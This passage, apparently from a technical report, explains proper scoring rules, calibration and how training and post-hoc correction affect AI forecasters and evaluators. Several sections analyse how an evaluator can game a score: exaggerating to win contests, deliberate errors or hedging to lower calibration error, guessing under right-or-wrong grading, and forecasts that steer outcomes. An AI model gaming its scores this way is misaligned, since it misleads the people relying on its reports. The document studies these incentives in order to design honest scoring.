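Propriety matters even when nobody is trying to influence a forecaster. Williams and Pettigrew, in *ACCURACY AND CALIBRATION*, derive it from an example Frank Ramsey gave in 1926. Someone faces a tray of toadstools, cannot tell which are wholesome, and has to give each the same probability of being wholesome. If 7 in 10 are wholesome, 70% should get the best score. Absolute error fails this test, because saying 100% for every toadstool gives an average error of 0.30 and saying 70% gives 0.42. Williams and Pettigrew consider measures of accuracy that add up over claims and change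 continuously with the stated probability. They prove that the ones that pass Ramsey's test are exactly those that come from strictly proper scores.

### Confident errors and the effort of learning more

The Brier and log scores both reward honesty, but the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The Brier loss on a single claim can't exceed 1. An evaluator that assigns 90% to a false claim already loses 0.81, so greater confidence can add at most 0.19. The log loss for a false claim is 2.3 at 90%, 9.2 at 99.99% and infinite at 100%.

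Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 100% to each of a thousand claims, and 1% of them are false. Its average Brier loss is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 if it had assigned 99%. The Brier score barely distinguishes "almost always" from "always", although a safety engineer would care a great deal about the difference. The average log loss is 0.056 at 99% and infinite at 100%.

Under the logarithmic score, if a tester records one answer wrongly in a test of 1,000 claims, an evaluator that was rightly certain of that answer gets an infinite loss, and its forecasts on the other 999 claims can't change its total. Testers can guard against this by treating any forecast above 99% as 99%, but then an evaluator gains nothing by distinguishing 99.5% from 99.99%.

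The choice of score also affects how much an evaluator gains from doing more research before answering. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied this in a 2021 paper that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarizes. In their model, an expert must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The expert can flip the coin as often as it likes today, at a fixed cost per flip, and stops when another flip isn't worth the cost. For each proper score, the researchers derived an index that measures the expected error of the expert's final report, and they found the score that minimizes this error.

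In the same model, if the expert starts out thinking every bias equally likely and estimates m after n flips, one more flip will change the estimate by an amount with variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3)². That variance is also the expected improvement in the Brier score, so a flip improves it less when the estimate is near 0 or 100%. The log score curves more sharply near 0 and 100%, which offsets the smaller changes in the estimate, so a flip improves the expected log score by about 1/(2(n + 3)²) whatever the estimate.

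Suppose we scale the payments so that an expert whose coin looks fair stops after about 100 flips under either score. If the coin instead seems to land heads about 5% of the time, the expert stops after about 40 flips under the Brier score but still after about 100 under the log score. An AI evaluator gathers evidence through searches and further reasoning rather than coin flips. The log score therefore gives a developer more reason than the Brier score does to pay for this extra work on questions about rare events, where the first estimate is already close to zero.

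A different score is best if the only aim is to get the forecaster to do the research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a forecaster who either makes an effort or doesn't, and a reward with a fixed maximum. The best score then has a V-shaped curve G, and the usual quadratic score can fall far short of it. For example, a claim may have a 50% chance of being true, which research would move to 90% or 10%. Research improves the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. A V-shaped score that pays one point for picking the right side of 50%, and nothing otherwise, raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.9. This incentive is two and a half times as strong, but it gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

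### When only calibration counts

Foster and Hart give an example in which it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is then as well calibrated as one who predicts each day correctly. An evaluator rewarded only for calibration can therefore always give the base rate without losing any reward.

An evaluator can also lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by making deliberate errors. Suppose it answers 300 questions in sequence and learns each answer before the next question. The first 100 claims are like coin flips, and it rightly gives each of them 50%. It knows that the next 100 claims are false and the last 100 are true. By chance, 54 of the first 100 turn out true, which is a typical deviation. If the evaluator stays honest, its ECE is a third of 0.04, or 0.013. If it instead gives 50% to eight of the claims it knows are false, 54 of the 108 claims at 50% are true,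 and its ECE falls to zero. Its Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.083 to 0.090, because each of the eight dishonest reports adds 0.25 to the total that is averaged over the 300 questions.

This example follows one in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* by Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024). They examined the existing calibration measures and found all of them far from truthful, meaning that honest forecasts can get a much worse expected result than dishonest ones. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a different fault in U-calibration, a measure designed around the decisions people base on forecasts. Under U-calibration, a forecaster can gain by exaggerating its uncertainty.

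Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can entirely remove the incentive to forecast dishonestly when questions come in sequence. This holds for any measure that, in the long run, gives a low error to calibrated forecasts and not to miscalibrated ones. Their simplest case assumes a measure that ignores the order of the questions. An evaluator correctly gives 50% to each of n claims about coin flips, and by a rare chance all of them turn out false. The next n claims are certain to be true. If the evaluator now says 100%, as it should, its record at 50% remains badly miscalibrated. If it keeps saying 50%, half of all the claims turn out true and its record looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that gives better scores to calibrated records must therefore reward the evaluator for dishonestly staying at 50%.

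Such a run of bad luck has a probability of only 1 in 2ⁿ, so the expected gain from dishonesty can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues use this to build measures under which honesty is very nearly the best strategy. They start with an ordinary measure, subtract an allowance for chance errors and add a small amount of the Brier score. Exactly truthful measures exist for evaluators that submit all their answers at once.

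A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still be well calibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can ruin its calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random, it can bring the stated and observed frequencies as close together as it likes, whatever the weather does.

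One simple method with this property uses a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a record for each:

1. If the record for one of the probabilities is accurate so far, or still empty, the forecaster states that probability.
2. Otherwise it looks for two neighbours, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too seldom after the higher one. There must be such a pair, since it can't have rained too seldom after a forecast of 0% or too often after one of 100%.
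3. It picks one of the two at random, and favours the one with the smaller accumulated error.

Rain would improve the record at 50% and worsen the one at 40%, while a dry day would do the reverse. If the third step uses the right odds, the expected improvement and damage almost cancel whether or not it rains. The average error shrinks to about the size of the gaps between probabilities in the list, so a finer list makes it smaller.

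The forecaster doesn't look at the clouds, and its method wouldn't detect that rain falls every second day. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures. The method needs to learn each outcome before making many more forecasts, so an AI evaluator couldn't use it on a batch of questions that settle next year. Calibration on such a batch is therefore better evidence of judgement, though the evaluator could still have achieved it by forecasting the base rate.

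### Seidenfeld's objection and the replies

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against calibration as a standard. He held that it encourages forecasters to hedge over a short series of questions, and that it can't show over a long series that one consistent set of opinions is better than another.

Scoring a forecaster on calibration alone can reward hedging. Suppose a forecaster has ten independent questions and believes that five of the claims each have a 90% chance of being true and the other five a 10% chance. If it reports those probabilities, its expected calibration error in Murphy's formula is 0.018, because chance moves the share of true claims in such small groups. If it reports 50% for all ten, the expected error is 0.009, because the share is more predictable in the larger group. The forecaster halves its expected calibration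 error by ignoring what it knows about the individual claims, but its expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

The long-run argument relies on Dawid's theorem that all forecasters with consistent beliefs are certain they will eventually be calibrated, so none of them can use this certainty to show that its opinions are better than the others'. Seidenfeld also objected to drawing a calibration curve from a set of questions, and using it to correct forecasts, without considering how the questions are connected. A hundred forecasts about firms that all depend on the same recession may provide little more evidence about calibration than one forecast.

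Most people who keep calibration as a criterion accept much of this and give calibration a smaller role. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) recounts DeGroot and Fienberg's argument from the early 1980s that a calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily good or useful, and that refinement has to be judged alongside calibration. *The calibration question* considers forecasters who look back on their own poor records. They may blame luck, but they have to weigh this against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate.

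Other people don't have to share a forecaster's certainty that it will be well calibrated in the long run. If an evaluator gave 90% to a hundred unrelated claims and only 60 were true, a council has good reason to discount its next 90%. Seidenfeld's objection is a strong argument against rewarding forecasters for calibration, but a much weaker one against using calibration to find out what is wrong with forecasts made under a proper score.

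### Contests and the choice of questions

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs, but many forecasters want to finish first. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and only the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If everyone is honest, they tie and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one forecaster says 100% while the others stay honest, that forecaster wins outright if the event happens. Exaggerating worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 (lower is better) but raises the chance of winning from 10% to 70%.

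Longer contests weaken this incentive but don't remove it. Over 20 independent questions of the same kind, a forecaster who says 80% every time beats nine honest rivals if at least 16 of the events happen. The chance of that is about 24%, still more than twice the one-in-ten chance of winning that an honest forecaster would have. The winner of a contest with many entrants is therefore more likely than the others to have exaggerated and been lucky. The same applies to public rankings of AI forecasters if most of the attention goes to the system at the top. A developer who enters several versions can also exaggerate in a different direction with each.

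Organizers can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by paying every entrant in proportion to its score. If there is only one prize, they can award it by a lottery in which each entrant's chance of winning rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the others' average. Entrants then have the best chance of winning if they forecast honestly, but a weaker forecaster will sometimes win.

A proper scoring rule also doesn't determine which questions a forecaster will choose to answer, so a forecaster graded on its average loss can improve its grade by skipping the hard ones.

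A grader can instead measure the improvement over a baseline probability b, such as the base rate or the price in a prediction market. An evaluator that believes the probability is p expects an improvement of (p − b)². This is 0.04 if it believes 70% and the baseline is 50%, but only 0.0001 if it believes 99% and the baseline is 98%. The evaluator therefore gains most from questions where it can add most to what people already know. It could still seek out questions with poorly chosen baselines, so the grader has to set them carefully.

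### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof of propriety assumed that the chance of the event stays the same whatever the forecaster says. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails when people act on a forecast in ways that affect the event.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their model, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the actual chance of a run equal to the forecast. The expected Brier losses for these forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The system therefore expects a better score from 10% or 90% than from 60%, because both make the outcome more predictable.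 It has no incentive to choose 10% over 90%, even though the bank will probably survive only if it forecasts 10%.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Suppose a tram line has a 70% chance of opening on time if the evaluator publishes a forecast of 70%, and every 10 points added to the published figure raise the true chance by 3 points, because the council hires drivers earlier. At 70%, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.21. If it publishes 85% instead, the true chance rises only to 74.5%, but the expected loss falls to 0.201, the lowest it can achieve. Overstating the chance adds to the loss, but the outcome also becomes more predictable, which reduces the loss by more.

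For the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance equals the strength of the forecast's influence on that chance times the report's distance from 50%, unless the best report is 0 or 100%. Here the gap is 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 percentage points. If raising the forecast by 10 points moved the true chance by only a tenth of a point, the gap would be at most half a point. The problem is therefore serious for a system that a central bank or a whole market follows, but negligible for most questions that an AI evaluator answers for one user.

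Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the score is only a partial remedy for the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that result from it. For yes-or-no questions, a proper score can make the gap as small as they like, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. An evaluator might gain a great deal from accuracy near 67% and almost nothing from accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The gap averaged 0.10, which they consider substantial, although the cases were artificial and the forecasts often strongly influenced the outcomes.

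Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of scores that avoids this within his model. Another approach changes how the forecaster improves its forecast. The forecaster treats the current chance of the event as fixed, adjusts its forecast to match, observes the new chance and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the forecast ends up matching the chance it produces. In the bank example, the forecast could still end at 90% rather than 10%, depending on where it started.

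### Right-or-wrong grading and the reward for guessing

Most tests of language models don't ask for probabilities. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that it would certainly miss by answering "I don't know".

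Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses persist partly because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still rate an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented details. This argument from incentives doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the grading.

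A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost c points and "I don't know" earn 0. An evaluator with confidence p in its answer expects p − c(1 − p) points from giving it. This is more than zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, and solving for c gives

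c = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which seems to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

One proposal is to add this rule to existing tests and state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers whenever it is at least 50% confident will outscore one that waits for 90% when the penalty for errors is light, but score lower when the penalty is heavy. The ranking then depends on a threshold that the developers had to guess. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can adapt and do best at every threshold. Testers can also check whether it adapts by tracking how often it answers and how often it errs as the threshold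 rises.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the penalty differently, to test products that search a collection of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the rule. The test shows how readily they guess in ordinary use, where users seldom state a threshold, but not whether they could follow one.

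Language models grade some of these tests and may accept a confident wrong answer, which weakens the penalty for errors. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, a nominal confidence threshold of 75% for answering falls to an effective 72%. If it accepts 30%, the threshold falls to 64%.

A test with one threshold is proper but not strictly proper. At a threshold of 75%, evaluators with 76% and 99% confidence both answer, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Asking at many thresholds solves this. Multiplying the points at each threshold t by 1 − t leaves every decision unchanged, and a right answer then earns 1 − t while a wrong one loses t. An evaluator that acts as if its confidence were q answers at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns q − q²/2 if its answer is right and loses q²/2 if it is wrong. In both cases, its score equals half a point if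 the answer is right, minus half the Brier loss. If its true confidence is 0.7, its expected score is 0.7q − q²/2, which is highest when q is 0.7.

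## How training and later correction change each criterion

A language model goes through several stages of training before anyone uses it as an evaluator, and these stages affect calibration and resolution differently.

### Next-word training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads a very large amount of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. The developer adjusts the model to raise the log score of the word that came next. This usually improves both resolution and calibration. Resolution rises as the model learns which words fit which passages. Calibration improves because a systematic error is easy to remove. If the words to which the model gives 80% appear only 70% of the time, changing the 80% to 70% raises the log score by an average of 0.028 per word, and further training will usually make that correction.

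The resulting probabilities measure how likely text is to appear, not how likely it is to be true. If half the pages on a subject repeat a myth, a calibrated model gives the myth's wording a probability of about 50%, although the myth is false. Exam questions are normally followed by the right answer, so the probability of the letter "B" after one is roughly the probability that B is right.

Calibration on single words also guarantees little about whole statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of old models that predicted each word from the previous two. These models were naturally calibrated on words but mostly produced gibberish.

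### Why a calibrated model invents rare facts

Kalai and Vempala define calibration for pieces of information instead of words. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in the kind of text it learned from. They prove that such a model must sometimes produce false statements, even if everything in its training text was true.

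The proof concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 lunch reports, and 5,000 of them describe a lunch that appears only once. If any one of those 5,000 had been missing, it would have been new to the model. The share of reports that appear once, here 50%, is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next true report will be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

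About half of a calibrated model's output must then be reports of lunches that aren't in its training data. Nearly all of these reports will be false, because the model can't distinguish the lunches that took place from the vastly more numerous combinations of person, dish, place and day that didn't. The model could avoid this by only repeating reports from its training data, but it would then be miscalibrated, producing them about twice as often as they occur in real text.

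In the simplest version of the result, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

With 10,000 reports, the last term is 0.07. If false reports outnumber true ones by a million to one, the term before it is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore invent at least 43% of its lunch reports.

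The bound assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. If people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version with weaker assumptions, but its error term grows with the amount of training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version gives no useful bound once the training text is large enough, and derives further lower bounds to complement it.

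The result does not imply that a model will invent the kinds of facts that appear many times in its training text, such as the titles of published articles, or make mistakes in arithmetic. Models do invent article titles, so this must have other causes, such as too little capacity to store all the real ones.

The result also doesn't mean that a calibrated evaluator has to make false claims. If asked whether a named person had a tuna sandwich on Tuesday, it can answer "0.1%" without inventing anything. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that false statements are inevitable. A model that declines to write about people's lunches when it has no information about them is less calibrated in their sense, because its output no longer resembles ordinary text, but most users would prefer it.

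### What preference training did to calibration

After pretraining, developers usually ask people to compare answers and then train the model to give the kind people prefer. The best-known evidence that this can worsen calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which shows that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam had a larger calibration error after this stage than before it. Kalai and Vempala reprint the report's two calibration curves and suggest that the developers gave up some calibration in exchange for fewer false statements.

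Training probably damages calibration because the reward doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. If answer B is right for 60% of some kind of question, and nothing distinguishes those questions from the rest, the model earns the most approval by choosing B every time. Training then pushes the probability of B towards 100%. This damages calibration but not necessarily resolution, because the model may still give higher probabilities to answers that are more often right.

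The GPT-4 curves describe the internal probabilities of one model, which is now several generations old. Users normally see a number the model writes in its answer. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that after preference training these written numbers were better calibrated than the internal probabilities, though still often too high. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that language models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence. Mei and colleagues (2025) found the same in models trained to reason at length, which could become more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

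### Adding a Brier term to a reward for right answers

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier loss from this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

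The point for a right answer is needed because the model chooses its own answer. If only the Brier loss counted, the model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and lose nothing. The table shows the expected reward under three schemes for a model that states its confidence honestly:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier term only | Right answer plus Brier term | Right answer plus log score |
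|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the combined Brier reward, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model always does best by giving its most probable answer. If the log score replaces the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest one whenever the best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper score will favor the most probable answer if the difference between its values for right and wrong answers is bounded and the point for a right answer is large enough, but the plain log score is unbounded.

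They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were much harder to answer than others. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets:

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
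| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Right answers plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on HotpotQA itself from 0.53 to 0.37, although Damani and colleagues conclude that it harms calibration. The figures suggest that the ECE fell because the model's accuracy rose by more than its confidence, which narrowed the gap between them. Its average confidence was about 93% before training. Afterward its accuracy was 63%, and a model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.37 if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the gap grew.

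Adding the Brier term to the reward improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, and Murphy's formula shows that most of this improvement was better calibration. The claim being judged is "this answer is right", so the base rate is the model's accuracy, and the base-rate uncertainty is about 0.23 for both trained models. The model trained with the ordinary reward had a calibration error of about 0.37², or 0.14, and almost no resolution. The model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error close to zero and a resolution of 0.02 to 0.03.

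The reward affected ECE far more than instructions to write or skip an analysis of uncertainty. The model with the Brier term wrote such an analysis before stating a confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model with the ordinary reward to write one, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results were less clear in a second experiment, on mathematics. A separate model trained to judge confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model with the Brier term (AUC 0.78 against 0.67). Calibration also transferred only partly to unfamiliar question sets, where the ECE was still large at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

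### Five proper scores compared as rewards

If the question is whether an event will happen, the model can't choose an easier claim to judge, so a proper score can be the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested five. All have the same best report, but they penalize errors differently:

- The log and Brier scores take their usual form.
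- The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast.
- The two Beta scores are weighted versions of the Brier score. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold at which a user might act on a forecast. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

The researchers started from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and kept 965 more for testing. Each question came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. During training the model answered each question eight times, and the method made answers more likely if their reward was above the average of the eight.

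A score's shape affects this process, even though honest forecasts have the best expected score under all five. The log score concentrates training on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a 5% forecast scores 1.6 higher than a 1% forecast under the log score, while a 60% forecast scores only 0.18 higher than a 50% forecast. Under the Brier score, the two differences are about the same, at 0.08 and 0.09.

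The usual version of the method divides the rewards for each question by their spread. The researchers left out this step to preserve the incentives of the proper score. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and all eight forecasts are near 10%. If the event happens, raising a forecast by one percentage point improves its Brier reward by about 0.018. If it doesn't, lowering the forecast by one point improves the reward by about 0.002. Since "no" is nine times as common, the two effects balance and the forecast stays at 10%. Dividing by the spread would make them equally strong for each question, so the forecast would drift towards zero.

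These were the results on the 965 test questions:

| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

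The answer was yes for 28.5% of these questions, so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier reward roughly doubled the model's advantage over this constant forecast. It improved the original model's score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031).

The differences between the rewards are much less certain. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUC, and the log-trained model had the best log score and ECE, but this comparison used only one training run for each reward. Over three runs with each of these two rewards, the average Brier score was slightly better with the log reward (0.1651) than with the Brier reward (0.1662), and the average AUC was 0.7395 for both. The log-trained models still had a lower ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, although individual runs varied a lot.

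One difference was consistent across the three runs. The researchers used a statistical model to separate three sources of error: bias, which makes forecasts too high or too low on average; noise, which is variation unrelated to the outcome; and lack of information. The Brier-trained models used more information but were noisier, and the log-trained models had less bias and noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces noise, so a developer who can do that may prefer the Brier reward. A developer who uses one answer at a time may prefer the log reward.

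The experiment covers one base model and one set of questions, and the researchers didn't tune the training separately for each reward. They also treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which limited the log score's penalty for extreme errors. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software built the question set. The results support training forecasters with a proper score, but give little reason to choose one of the better-performing scores over another.

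### Correcting the probabilities after training

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its probabilities afterwards. Most corrections of this kind work on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Platt scaling replaces the log-odds with

a × log-odds + b

and fits a and b to questions with known answers. If a is greater than 1, the correction pushes forecasts away from 50%, and if a is between 0 and 1 it pulls them in. The number b moves all forecasts up or down. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling is the same correction with b = 0 and a equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

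Both are one-to-one corrections when applied to an evaluator's final probabilities, so they can repair calibration but can't change resolution or, if a is positive, AUC. They help most when the evaluator separates cases well but gives them the wrong probabilities. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, for example, the probability that the model trained with the ordinary reward gave to the words of its own answer had the highest AUC of any method on HotpotQA, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36. A fitted correction could have removed much of that error.

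A correction with more adjustable numbers isn't necessarily better. To correct the word probabilities inside three small models, Lamb and colleagues compared a single temperature with a method that sets a different temperature for each word and a version of Platt scaling with two numbers for every word in the vocabulary. The single temperature generally worked best. They argue that the more flexible methods end up fitting filler words, which have little to do with whether an answer is right.

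The AIA Forecaster, a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, uses Platt scaling to correct the opposite of overconfidence. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge when they forecast events. A model might say 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or 95% when the outcome is already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected could happen. Changing the instructions made little difference. The system therefore multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73:

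| Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 85% | 95% |
| 95% | 99.4% |

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, this correction improved the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction is one-to-one, so the whole gain comes from lower calibration error. The researchers took the factor from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to the test questions. Fitting a and b on a different set of questions instead gave a score of 0.1104. Isotonic regression fitted on that set reached only 0.1134, which agrees with Ferrer and Ramos's warning that the method overfits easily.

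Alur and colleagues note that the correction makes a forecast worse if it starts on the wrong side of 50%. Even on the right side, changing a group of forecasts from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if the events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 60% of the time, the change makes the score worse by 0.035. The same factor would therefore worsen the scores of an evaluator that is already calibrated.

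They suspect that preference training causes the hedging, but averaging could explain at least part of it. Independent hints can together support a more extreme probability than the average of the forecasts based on them. If two such hints each move a claim from 50% to 70%, for example, the average is 70%, but together they support about 84%, which has twice the log-odds. Human forecasts show a similar pattern. When Alur and colleagues tried the same correction on the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, multiplying the log-odds by 1.72 worked best.

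### Search and combined forecasts

Search can raise resolution, which a one-to-one correction can't. An evaluator that has read little about two questions may give both 60%. A search can show that the first event was announced yesterday and the second was cancelled, and the evaluator can then give them 97% and 2%.

Alur and colleagues tested the effect of search before applying any correction. The Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with three search queries written in advance, and 0.1140 when the model could choose each query based on earlier results. With a weaker search provider, the queries written in advance improved the score only to 0.1217. Weaker search providers may help explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search.

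The events in this test had already happened, so a search could accidentally return the answer. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results did. In a pessimistic check, they replaced the forecast with 50% for every question with several suspicious results, and the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

They also ran the system on prediction markets that were still open, so no answer could leak. On the 64 that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A score of 0.361 is worse than saying 50% every time, so the system without search must have been badly calibrated as well as poorly informed. Pushing uninformed forecasts away from 50% may have made the score worse.

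Combining forecasts can help even when no single forecast improves. For any question, the average squared error of several forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so the mean never scores worse than the forecasts do on average. On ForecastBench, one run of the system scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, which implies that repeated forecasts of the same event had a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Such random variation puts likely and unlikely events in the same group, so removing it can raise resolution. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, taking the median of five forecasts from the Brier-trained model raised its AUC from 0.751 to 0.771, which no strictly increasing correction could have done.

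How a system combines the forecasts also affects its score. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read the ten forecasts and choose the best, it scored 0.1191, worse than the plain mean. A model that read them and wrote its own forecast scored 0.1168 and tended to give too much weight to outliers. The version they adopted finds the points on which the ten runs disagree, searches for evidence on them, and replaces the mean only when it is highly confident in the change. It scored 0.1125. The complete system scored 0.1076, the same as the corrected mean of ten forecasts, so it isn't clear how much this method of combining forecasts adds once the correction is applied.

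Combining a stronger forecaster's predictions with a weaker one's can improve them if the two draw on different information. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about one third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106. On 76 easier questions, where the system did better than the market, adding the market price didn't help.

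Search also makes an evaluator's confidence harder to calibrate, because the final answer depends on a long series of steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole series. Suppose a search takes ten steps and each is right 90% of the time. All ten are right 35% of the time if the errors are independent, 90% if the errors always occur together, and never if no two errors occur together. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Combining the results from all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A developer who gives an evaluator longer searches therefore needs to recheck its calibration at the new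 length, even if each step is as reliable as before.

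## What tests of current AI systems have measured

Most published tests of AI evaluators measure either their forecasts of events or their confidence in their own answers. Public rankings usually give each system one overall score. Several recent studies split that score into calibration and resolution, which often changes how to interpret the ranking.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

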